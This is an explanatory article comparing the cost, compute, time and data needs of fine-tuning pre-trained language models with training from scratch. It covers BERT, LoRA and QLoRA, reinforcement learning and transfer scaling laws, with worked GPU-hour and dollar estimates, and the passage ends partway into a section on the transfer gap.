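# Fine-tuning a pre-trained model instead of training from scratch: savings in cost and time, and the effect on the speed of experiments

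## What is reused when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained on other, usually broader, material. To make an AI model for a particular purpose, developers normally take a general model and train it a little more on examples of the task, which costs a small fraction of what the general model cost to make. The saving depends on what the new model reuses from the old one and on who paid to train the old one.

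Fine-tuning reuses the pre-trained model's weights. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The smaller version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 110 million of them, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Training from scratch begins with random weights. The network turns an example into an output, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program makes one such update per batch of examples, thousands or millions of times.

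Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In this stage, a language model learns to predict hidden or upcoming tokens, which are units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it and the developer can use billions of words. The result is a base model. It is called an open-weight model if its owner publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify.

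Developers measure training work in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a training run's total grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. GPU-hours are easier to price, but newer processors do more work per hour, so GPU-hours from different years can't be compared directly.

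Fine-tuning covers several different procedures. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on inputs paired with the right answers. Continued pre-training keeps the same prediction task but uses different text, often billions of tokens from a new domain. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), for example, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on ordinary prose and then on Python code. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes several attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and the updates make the high-scoring attempts more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, attributes the step-by-step reasoning of current models to this procedure.

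LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can go with any of these, because it only limits which numbers the updates may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each weight matrix W of the base model and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

W′ = W + BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r very small. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, a square matrix holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

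### Four days and one hour

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained two models on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by having them fill in hidden words and judge whether one passage follows another. The smaller model took four days on 4 Cloud TPUs (Google's AI processors, 16 chips in all), and the larger one, with 340 million weights, took four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips). They write that anyone starting from the pre-trained weights can replicate the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU.

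For the larger model, pre-training took 16 × 96 = 1,536 device-hours, and fine-tuning took at most one. Pre-training also took far more updates, a million of them on 256 sequences each. Fine-tuning for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, took three passes in batches of 32 over datasets of 2,500 to 392,000 examples, or roughly 230 to 37,000 updates depending on the dataset.

This is a saving of 1,500 times only for a developer who would otherwise pre-train BERT again. A developer could also skip pre-training and train a random network on the task examples alone. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with fine-tuning by training the same large network on four datasets, once from BERT's weights and once from random ones. Fine-tuning took three to five passes over the data, while training from random weights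 took eight passes on one dataset and sixteen on the other three.

So the saving is now a factor of roughly 1.5 to 5, far smaller than 1,500. But even with the extra passes, the randomly initialized networks usually did poorly on examples they had not seen, especially when the dataset was small, and even when their training loss was comparable.

### Why the pre-trained start needs less training

A network trained from scratch to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable starts with random weights, so its first layers turn the words into noise and every later layer works on that noise. Training has to develop internal detectors for words, negation and grammar, which researchers call features, and at the same time learn to turn their output into a classification, guided only by the errors in that classification. Pre-training has already produced many of these features, because a network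 cannot predict missing words well without them. Fine-tuning then has to connect the existing features to a new output.

After fine-tuning BERT, Hao and colleagues found that the most important changes were in the layers near the output. Resetting the lowest eight of the 24 layers to their pre-trained values did not reduce accuracy dramatically, but resetting the top eight raised the loss sharply. Training from BERT's weights also took a more direct path, with the loss falling almost steadily towards the end point, while training from random weights spent its first few passes through the data moving in directions that diverged from where it finished. *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (2024) offers a compatible explanation, based on experiments across several architectures and datasets. A network trained from scratch temporarily learns things irrelevant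 to the task and later discards them, while a pre-trained network mostly avoids doing so.

The weights of an image model can stay close to their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a network pre-trained on photographs on other photographs, clip art, sketches and chest X-rays. In every case, it converged faster than a network trained from scratch. On the new photographs, each fine-tuned network ended about 165 units from the pre-trained weights. Two separately fine-tuned networks were about 193 units apart, compared with about 815 for two networks trained from scratch.

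A short distance suggests that few numbers need to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, by training 200 numbers that a random projection spread over all the weights. On one paraphrase test, this reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used RL to train only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

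The gain is smaller against another baseline. Morris and colleagues also list a starting score of 88.2% for the same model, taken from another team's evaluation, which would make the gain less than four points. They also note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Results on harder tests are better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

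Fine-tuning needs fewer examples for the same reason. If the model already has the features, it only has to learn from the examples how to use them, or learn the one that is missing. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a version of this for a toy case. Their target consists of m + 1 features, and the model has learned m of them in pre-training. A number of examples proportional to the input dimension d is enough to learn the last one, however large m is, but the same number is too few when training starts from random weights. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, so it can't be used to estimate how many examples a large language model needs.

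Feature reuse explains only part of the speed-up. Neyshabur and colleagues cut their images into blocks, some as small as single pixels, and shuffled them, which left no shapes for the pre-trained features to detect. Training from random weights slowed drastically, while training from pre-trained weights stayed about as fast as before, which they attribute to low-level statistics of the pixel values. In medical imaging, *Transfusion* (2019) attributes part of the speed-up to the suitable scale of pre-trained weights, and finds meaningful reuse only in the lowest layers. Simple synthetic edge filters in the first layer worked as well as pre-trained ones. If this holds beyond medical imaging, developers can get part of the speed-up by scaling random weights well, and comparisons with poorly scaled random weights overstate the benefit of pre-training.

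Researchers still disagree about how far modern fine-tuning redirects abilities a model already has rather than building new ones. This matters for cost because building an ability should take more training than redirecting one. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks into which they had built known abilities. Fine-tuning rarely altered those abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" of changes over them, and removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour.

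RL on language models often looks similar. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. The sample is small and the problems are easy, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky, since each needed only a short number and the model had 64 tries. The paper also concludes that sustained RL can add modest new reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports findings on both sides, including solutions after RL that the base model did not produce.

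How much of a pre-trained model is reused seems to depend a good deal on the training signal. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine base models with reasoning models trained from them. They let each base model write the text, but where the reasoning model would have continued differently, they nudged the base model's internal activity towards a particular kind of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. This recovered about 76% of the gap on mathematics tests for RL-trained models, but 11% for models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while supervised training on another model's reasoning installs new ones. The low score could also mean that nudging works poorly on those models (recovery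 rose to 15–20% in the two largest), but the contrast held in both comparisons at equal size. It is therefore too strong to say, as a general rule, that fine-tuning only redirects what a model can already do.

### Compute, data, calendar time and staff effort

People say that fine-tuning is "cheaper" or "faster" and mean at least four different things, which do not move together.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run performs, while calendar time is how long the run takes. BERT's two versions both took four days to pre-train, but the larger one used four times as much hardware, so a figure in days indicates little about compute without the number of machines.

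Training fewer weights does not reduce memory or training time in the same proportion. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000, but the memory for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about a third of the original, and training sped up by 25%. The factor of 10,000 therefore overstates the cost saving by more than three orders of magnitude. Most of the arithmetic remains because every example still has to go through all the frozen weights.

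Fine-tuning also reduces the data needed for the target task. The smallest GLUE task that BERT was fine-tuned on had 2,500 labelled examples, too few to pre-train a language model. Hernandez and colleagues measure this saving as effective data transferred, the extra target-domain data that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned one. Where experts must write or label each example, this saving may be worth more than the saving in compute.

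Staff effort is the hardest to measure because papers seldom report it. Devlin and colleagues surely saved work by adding only one output layer per task, where earlier systems often had an architecture designed for the task. But they also tried four learning rates for every GLUE task and, with the larger model on small datasets, restarted several times from different random seeds. The "at most an hour" figure is for one run. Somebody also has to assemble the examples and check the results, and a cheaper run doesn't shorten that work.

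### Who pays for the base model

The hour on one Cloud TPU is the marginal cost, which the person reusing the weights pays. The full cost includes pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues compare compute "ignoring pre-training", which they say makes sense for a developer using an existing model. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Google Research's announcement of the release, the developers expected that most language researchers who used BERT would never need to pre-train their own model.

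For the world as a whole somebody did pay, and the fair share of each use is the pre-training cost divided by the number of reuses. For the larger BERT, in device-hours:

1,536 ÷ 1 = 1,536; 1,536 ÷ 100 ≈ 15; 1,536 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.15

With one user, the route through pre-training costs 1,537 device-hours. With ten thousand, it costs little more than the fine-tuning run itself.

Whether reuse reduces total compute depends on what those users would have done without the base model. Suppose pre-training takes P device-hours, one fine-tuning run takes F, and reaching the same result without the base model takes S. With n reuses, the total falls when P/n + F is less than S, which requires S to be larger than F and n to be greater than P/(S − F). If every user would have repeated the pre-training, reuse saves compute from the second user onward. If each could have got an equally good result from a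 small purpose-built model in 10 device-hours (an invented figure), BERT needs 171 reuses before the total falls.

Popular base models probably meet that threshold easily, though the cost of a base model that nobody reuses isn't shared at all. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and image models, and *From Tokens To Agents* points to a public list of fine-tuned versions of a single model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither the number nor the list shows how many of these are in use, or how they divide among base models.

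A fair comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch must therefore use the same task, reach the same quality, and count the same things on both sides. Comparing four days of pre-training with an hour of fine-tuning does not meet this standard, because the four days produce a general model and the hour produces a classifier. Hao and colleagues counted passes for the same task, but not for the same quality. Hernandez and colleagues come closest, comparing models of equal size at equal loss on unseen Python code and stating openly that they do not count pre-training.

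## How to price a training run and a fine-tuning run

Compute is the easiest cost of a training run to estimate from outside, because a developer who publishes a model's size and the amount of training text has published most of what the estimate needs. The usual rule is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model in training.

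The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To turn a token into a prediction, the network does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Learning from the error adds 4 FLOP, because every layer needs two more calculations of the same size: one passes the error to the layer below, and the other computes how the layer's own parameters should change. Fine-tuning that updates every parameter uses the same steps, so the same rule applies.

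Getting from FLOP to a bill takes three more lines:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (FLOP per second that each GPU achieves × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × rental price per GPU-hour

calendar time = GPU-hours ÷ number of GPUs

The calculation must use the speed the GPU achieves in training, which is well below the manufacturer's peak because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 to 42% of the peak on GH200s, which are recent Nvidia processors. Using the peak speed would have underestimated the cost of those runs by more than half. Using the rental price also assumes that somebody else uses the GPUs once the run is over. A company that owns its hardware also pays for the idle time between runs, as Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) describes.

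N and D are easy to get wrong too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion per token, so using the total for N overstates the compute ninefold. The GPUs still have to hold all 30.5 billion in memory. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), this model, once fine-tuned, did about as well as an ordinary model with 8.5 billion parameters.

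D includes padding, the blank filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. In one extra training stage, Minder and colleagues put a single document in each 2,048-token sequence and filled the rest with padding. For their 3-billion-parameter model, this stage took about 1,900 GPU-hours, nearly a third of what ordinary pre-training had used. They estimate that if they had packed the documents tightly, the stage would have taken roughly as many GPU-hours as the last tenth of pre-training, which it replaced. Fine-tuning examples are often short, so leaving out padding can make a fine-tuning estimate much too low.

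### A 6.9-billion-parameter model from start to finish

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to study how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. Each version saw 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. They used 256 GH200s, got about 449 trillion FLOP per second from each, and assumed a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. The formula gives:

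6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.28 × 10²² FLOP

2.28 × 10²² ÷ (449 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 14,100 GPU-hours

14,100 × $1.75 ≈ $24,700

14,100 ÷ 256 ≈ 55 hours

Tice and colleagues themselves put an end-to-end run at about 20,000 GPU-hours and $35,000, which is 42% more. On 256 GPUs, a run of 20,000 GPU-hours takes a little over three days.

Their total includes post-training, the fine-tuning that turns the base model into an assistant, but this accounts for only about 130 of the 5,900 missing GPU-hours. The supervised part covered about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 100 GPU-hours by the formula. A further stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, took 5 hours on 6 GPUs, or 30 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues also give the same rounded figure of 20,000 GPU-hours for training the base model alone.

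Part of the remainder probably comes from attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones in the same passage. The formula leaves out this computation, which grows per token with the length of the passage. Tice and colleagues lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens for the last 50 billion tokens. In a network of typical shape for this size (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide), attention would add roughly 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours over the whole run. The rest could come from restarts, saving copies of the model, testing, and stretches when the GPUs ran below 449 trillion FLOP per second, but that is a guess.

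The formula does better on the two models that Minder and colleagues trained:

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per second per GPU | GPU-hours by formula | GPU-hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 382 trillion | 740 | 790 |
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 415 trillion | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 449 trillion | 14,100 | about 20,000 |

Their reported hours are 5 to 7% above the formula's estimate. But these hours are the number of updates multiplied by the seconds per update, so they exclude time lost to interruptions, which the 20,000 hours may well include. Three models are a small sample, but someone setting a budget would still be wise to add a margin of up to 40% to the formula's estimate.

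### The price of another billion tokens

Suppose a developer takes the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model and trains all of it on a further billion tokens, perhaps of medical or legal text. The model and the GPUs are the same, so the cost is in proportion to the tokens:

20,000 ÷ 550 ≈ 36 GPU-hours

$35,000 ÷ 550 ≈ $64

On eight rented GPUs, this takes about four and a half hours. The formula alone gives 26 GPU-hours and $45, whereas the proportional figures include any overhead from the original run. Tice and colleagues ran a stage of exactly this length on some of their models, using the 16,384-token passages, so theirs probably cost somewhat more than $64.

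The ratio of 550 to 1 is the ratio of the token counts. When both runs use the same model, N cancels, and so do the GPU's speed and price. Training all of a model's weights costs as much per token in fine-tuning as in pre-training, so the entire saving comes from needing fewer tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens would cost about $6,400, and the ratio would fall to 5.5 to 1.

The price per token is similar for a second model, EvoLM-4B. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of training this research model, which another team built, to find which kind of training raises test scores most cheaply. The paper assumes Nvidia A100s, an older processor, rented at $1.50 an hour each and running at 40% of peak speed. Pre-training on 320 billion tokens then costs about $26,000, or $82 per billion tokens. That is more than the $64 in the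 first example, even though EvoLM-4B is the smaller model, because an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the GH200s used there. Both figures are estimates based on assumed rental prices.

Haupt and colleagues also estimate that 500,000 supervised examples cost about $100. This is the price of having a large model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, write 500,000 mathematics problems with solutions through Amazon's cloud at $2.40 per million tokens. It includes no training, so the 260-fold difference between it and the $26,000 for pre-training does not show how much cheaper fine-tuning is. The estimate allows 50 tokens for each problem and 200 for each solution, but then multiplies the cost of the problems by 0.75 and the cost of the solutions by 0.25. There is no obvious reason for these weights, since the token counts already reflect the length of each part. Without them, the examples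 cost about $300.

Training on the examples costs even less than buying them. One pass over their 125 million tokens costs about $10 at $82 per billion. Pre-training therefore takes about 2,600 times as much compute as fine-tuning. If the developer also has to buy the examples, the ratio drops to between 80 and 240, depending on the weights. The proportions were similar in Minder and colleagues' project, where generating answers for fine-tuning took about 160 GPU-hours, while one pass of the 3-billion-parameter model over the 300,000 examples needs only about two GPU-hours of arithmetic at pre-training speed.

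### What LoRA and QLoRA save

LoRA saves a lot of memory by training only its small added matrices, called an adapter. For every parameter it updates, the training program also stores a gradient, which records how the parameter should change, and usually two running averages of past gradients. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article on when the method works, notes that each of these extra numbers often takes more space than the parameter itself. As a result, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

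For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the parameters take 13.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A gradient and two averages at four bytes each add another 83 gigabytes, for a total of about 97, which is more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and averages. If it has 1% as many parameters as the model, it adds about one gigabyte, and the total falls to 15. (Both methods also need room for the intermediate results of each batch.)

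QLoRA goes further by storing the frozen parameters in four bits, a quarter of the usual space, so the same model takes about 3.5 gigabytes plus the adapter. QLoRA can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU in about 24 hours, according to *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025). That model's parameters alone take 32.5 gigabytes at four bits each, compared with 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

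Neither method saves nearly as much compute. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token, LoRA removes only the 2 used to calculate changes to the frozen parameters. It still needs 2 for the pass through the model and 2 to carry the error back through the frozen layers to the adapters below. That leaves two thirds of the compute, matching the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. For the billion-token run above, the bill falls from $64 to $43 at best. The saving can be smaller in practice, and Hu and colleagues shortened GPT-3's fine-tuning by only about a quarter. QLoRA removes no further arithmetic, and it adds some work because the GPU has to expand the four-bit numbers before multiplying with them.

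LoRA therefore matters most to people who could not otherwise fit the model on their hardware. They can rent one GPU instead of several, though the run takes longer. They give up little if the adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning would.

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters of many sizes and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each update) in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at the same loss. This required adapters on all layers. LoRA did worse when the dataset held more than the adapter could store, and in some cases when each update used a large batch of examples.

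Later tests mostly agree but are less favourable to LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues at the AI company Baseten fine-tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of customer data, with 5,000 examples per run. LoRA never beat full fine-tuning in 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small, and it typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. That is close enough for most purposes, and LoRA may also cost less to tune, because one learning rate was close to the best at every model size and a developer can therefore skip much of the search.

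A badly chosen learning rate can make a fine-tuning method look worse than it is. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. The gap closed when they chose both methods' learning rates by the same search, but they did this for only one of the two models. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that the many modified versions of LoRA perform about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. It doesn't compare them with full fine-tuning, so it gives a reason to use plain LoRA over the modified versions but no evidence that LoRA is an adequate substitute for full fine-tuning.

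LoRA often isn't enough for continued pre-training on a large body of new text. Alderete and colleagues cite Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. A larger adapter closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. A developer with billions of tokens of new material should probably budget for full fine-tuning.

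### Why reinforcement learning costs more per example

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data already contains the right answer, so the GPU can process all its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time. At each step, the GPU reads the parameters from memory and does little arithmetic with them. Running many attempts in parallel helps, but generation still usually uses the hardware less efficiently than training.

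Haupt and colleagues work this out for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes 8 attempts of 512 tokens at each problem. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since there is no error to pass back yet. The update that follows takes the usual 6. They assume that the GPU reaches 20% of its peak speed while generating and 40% while updating:

generation: 4,096 tokens × 2 × 4 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 0.53 seconds on an A100

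update: 4,096 tokens × 6 × 4 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 0.79 seconds

Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but 40% of the time. The total cost is about $0.00055 per reinforcement-learning problem, rounded to $0.0005. Training on one 250-token supervised example costs about $0.00002, so a reinforcement-learning problem costs about 27 times as much. Most of the difference comes from its length of 4,096 tokens, since reinforcement learning costs only about 1.7 times as much per token.

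The cost therefore depends heavily on the length of the attempts. Reasoning models write long ones, and Thinking Machines Lab capped them at 8,192 tokens in its larger reinforcement-learning runs, 16 times the length that Haupt and colleagues assume. At 8,192 tokens per attempt, a problem with 8 attempts would cost nearly a cent, and attention also takes more compute per token in longer passages.

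Generation can also take more than 40% of the time. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) gives timings for a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes attempts and learns from a stronger model's judgement of each token. When the small model wrote its attempts during training, a run took 9 hours 19 minutes with long reasoning and 5 hours 15 minutes without it. Using attempts prepared in advance cut these times to 3 hours 34 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. The comparison is only a rough measure of generation time, because the shorter times exclude the time spent preparing the attempts and the prepared attempts did not come from the model in training. Still, it suggests that generation took well over half of the time.

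LoRA suits reinforcement learning because each attempt provides little information for the model to learn. In one Thinking Machines experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, and each attempt was marked only right or wrong. That gives at most about 320,000 bits of information, while the smallest possible adapter for that model has 3 million parameters. Adapters of this size matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' tests, but they don't reduce the cost of generating the attempts.

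The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives actual compute totals for two fine-tuning runs that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 1,800 for on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6, and distillation raised it to 74.4. Distillation scored higher with about a tenth of the GPU-hours, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, and the 1,800 hours exclude the compute used to train that model. Neither total includes the earlier distillation that produced the shared starting model.

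At $1.75 an hour, the 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning cost about $31,000, nearly what Tice and colleagues paid to train a somewhat smaller model from scratch. Pre-training a leading model takes far more compute, because it uses tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab. At the speed in the worked example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would need about 890,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning run used 2% of that.

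Reinforcement learning on a model of this size can also cost far less than $31,000. *LatentGym* (2026), which tests whether a model can learn from a series of related tasks, includes 28 reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-8B that took about 4,530 A100-hours in all, or roughly 160 per run. At $1.50 an hour, a run costs about $240. Even allowing for the different tasks and possibly different GPUs, the two prices differ by a factor of about a hundred, so an estimate needs the number of problems, the attempts per problem and the length of the attempts.

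### How people inflate the ratio

Comparing models of different sizes is a common way to exaggerate the saving. Pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost 550 times as much as training it on a billion more tokens. If the billion tokens are used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead, the ratio rises to about 2,200. The extra factor of four comes from using a smaller model, which would have reduced the cost of pre-training by the same factor.

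Quoting only the last successful run has a similar effect. One fine-tuning run in *LatentGym* took 160 GPU-hours, but all 28 runs and the tests of the resulting models took about 4,860. (The paper gives a total of 5,860, but its subtotals add up to a thousand less.) The study needed all those runs for its comparisons. Most fine-tuning projects also make several attempts before they keep one, and pre-training projects discard runs too. Comparing the full budget of a pre-training project with only the final run of a fine-tuning project distorts the ratio.

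The largest ratios come from comparing the cost of pre-training a frontier model with the cost of fine-tuning a much smaller one. If every token used every parameter, pre-training a trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula, or about $65 million at the speed and price in the worked example. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would cost about $6,500, which gives a ratio of 10,000 to one. Using the $64 fine-tune from the worked example instead raises the ratio to a million to one, but that fine-tune is of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose own pre-training cost $35,000.

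## How to estimate the data that pre-training replaces

To measure how much data pre-training replaces, a researcher fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a small set of examples, then trains the same network from random weights on larger and larger sets until it matches the fine-tuned model.

Howard and Ruder (2018) made an early comparison of this kind in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They pre-trained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on 100 labelled film reviews. It then classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable about as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many labelled reviews. The factor was 20 for sorting news articles by topic. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 100, but in that experiment the model also trained on 50,000 unlabelled film reviews, which are data from the target task too, even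 if they cost less than labelled ones.

Pre-training helped less when Howard and Ruder used their full training sets. It cut the error rate by 47% on a set of about 5,500 questions, by 11% on 25,000 film reviews, and by 2.5% on 120,000 news articles. The three tasks differ, so size may not be the only reason for the decline.

### A formula for the data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues found the same decline within a single task, predicting Python code. They trained transformers, the type of network used in current language models, in sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. Some models started from random weights, some had been pre-trained on English text, and some had been pre-trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They then trained each model on a fixed amount of Python until its loss on unseen Python stopped improving.

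Hernandez and colleagues found that the effective data transferred, D_T, follows

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, D_T is the extra Python that training from scratch would need (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token. They fitted the other three constants to their results:

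| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The constant k sets the overall amount of transfer. The exponent β describes how transfer grows with the size of the model. It was the same for both kinds of pre-training, so Hernandez and colleagues think it depends only on the architecture and the target data. The exponent α describes how transfer grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. They treat it as a measure of the distance between the pre-training data and the target, with a smaller α meaning that the two are closer.

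Take a model with 100 million parameters, pre-trained on text, and a developer who has 3 million characters of Python (roughly 100,000 lines):

100,000,000^0.38 ≈ 1,096

3,000,000^0.18 ≈ 14.65

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 14.65 × 1,096 ≈ 305 million characters

Pre-training is therefore equivalent to about 100 times the developer's own data. With 300 million characters of Python, the same calculation gives 700 million characters, or about 2.3 times as much data as the developer has. Increasing the developer's data a hundredfold little more than doubles the amount transferred.

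| Developer's own Python (characters) | Transferred from text | Multiple of own data | Transferred from text and code | Multiple of own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 305 million | 100 | 960 million | 320 |
| 30 million | 460 million | 15 | 1.2 billion | 40 |
| 300 million | 700 million | 2.3 | 1.5 billion | 5 |

So a claim that pre-training is "worth 100 times the data" means little without the amount of fine-tuning data, and a factor measured on a small pilot set will be too high for the full project. The multiple in the last row also leaves out the developer's own 300 million characters. With those included, the fine-tuned model performs like one trained from scratch on a billion characters, or 3.3 times as many as the developer has.

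Pre-training on other programming languages transfers about three times as much data as pre-training on text when the developer has 3 million characters, and about twice as much at 300 million. These ratios are smaller than the elevenfold difference in k because α is lower for pre-training on other programming languages.

A larger base model can also substitute for more data. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raises D_T by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, about the same increase as from a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. If someone has already published the larger model, using it may be cheaper than collecting more data, although each training token then takes ten times as much compute.

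### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives 142 million characters transferred, about 475 times the fine-tuning data. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from their own plot. A factor of two is small for a fit that covers several orders of magnitude, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to pay for 10,000 labelled examples or 20,000.

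It also holds only when data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimate, for each model size, how much Python would bring the model within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python. Their low-data regime ends at a tenth of that amount. Beyond it, the loss curves lie nearly on top of each other, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data, and the fit breaks down. (With plentiful data, pre-training can even leave a small model worse off than training from scratch.)

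The largest models in the experiments were roughly a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so even a 7-billion-parameter model is outside the tested range. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolate to GPT-3, estimating that text pre-training alone is worth about 370 million characters of Python, but they call the estimate speculative. They also tested only one target language and measured only next-token prediction loss. They don't know whether the formula would hold for supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

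Most of the benefit of pre-training on English text seems to come from transfer, not from Python contained in the text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data increased by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that the text contained much less Python than that.

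### The transfer gap

English and Python are only one pair. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared five targets, using a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models in 2021:

L = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E

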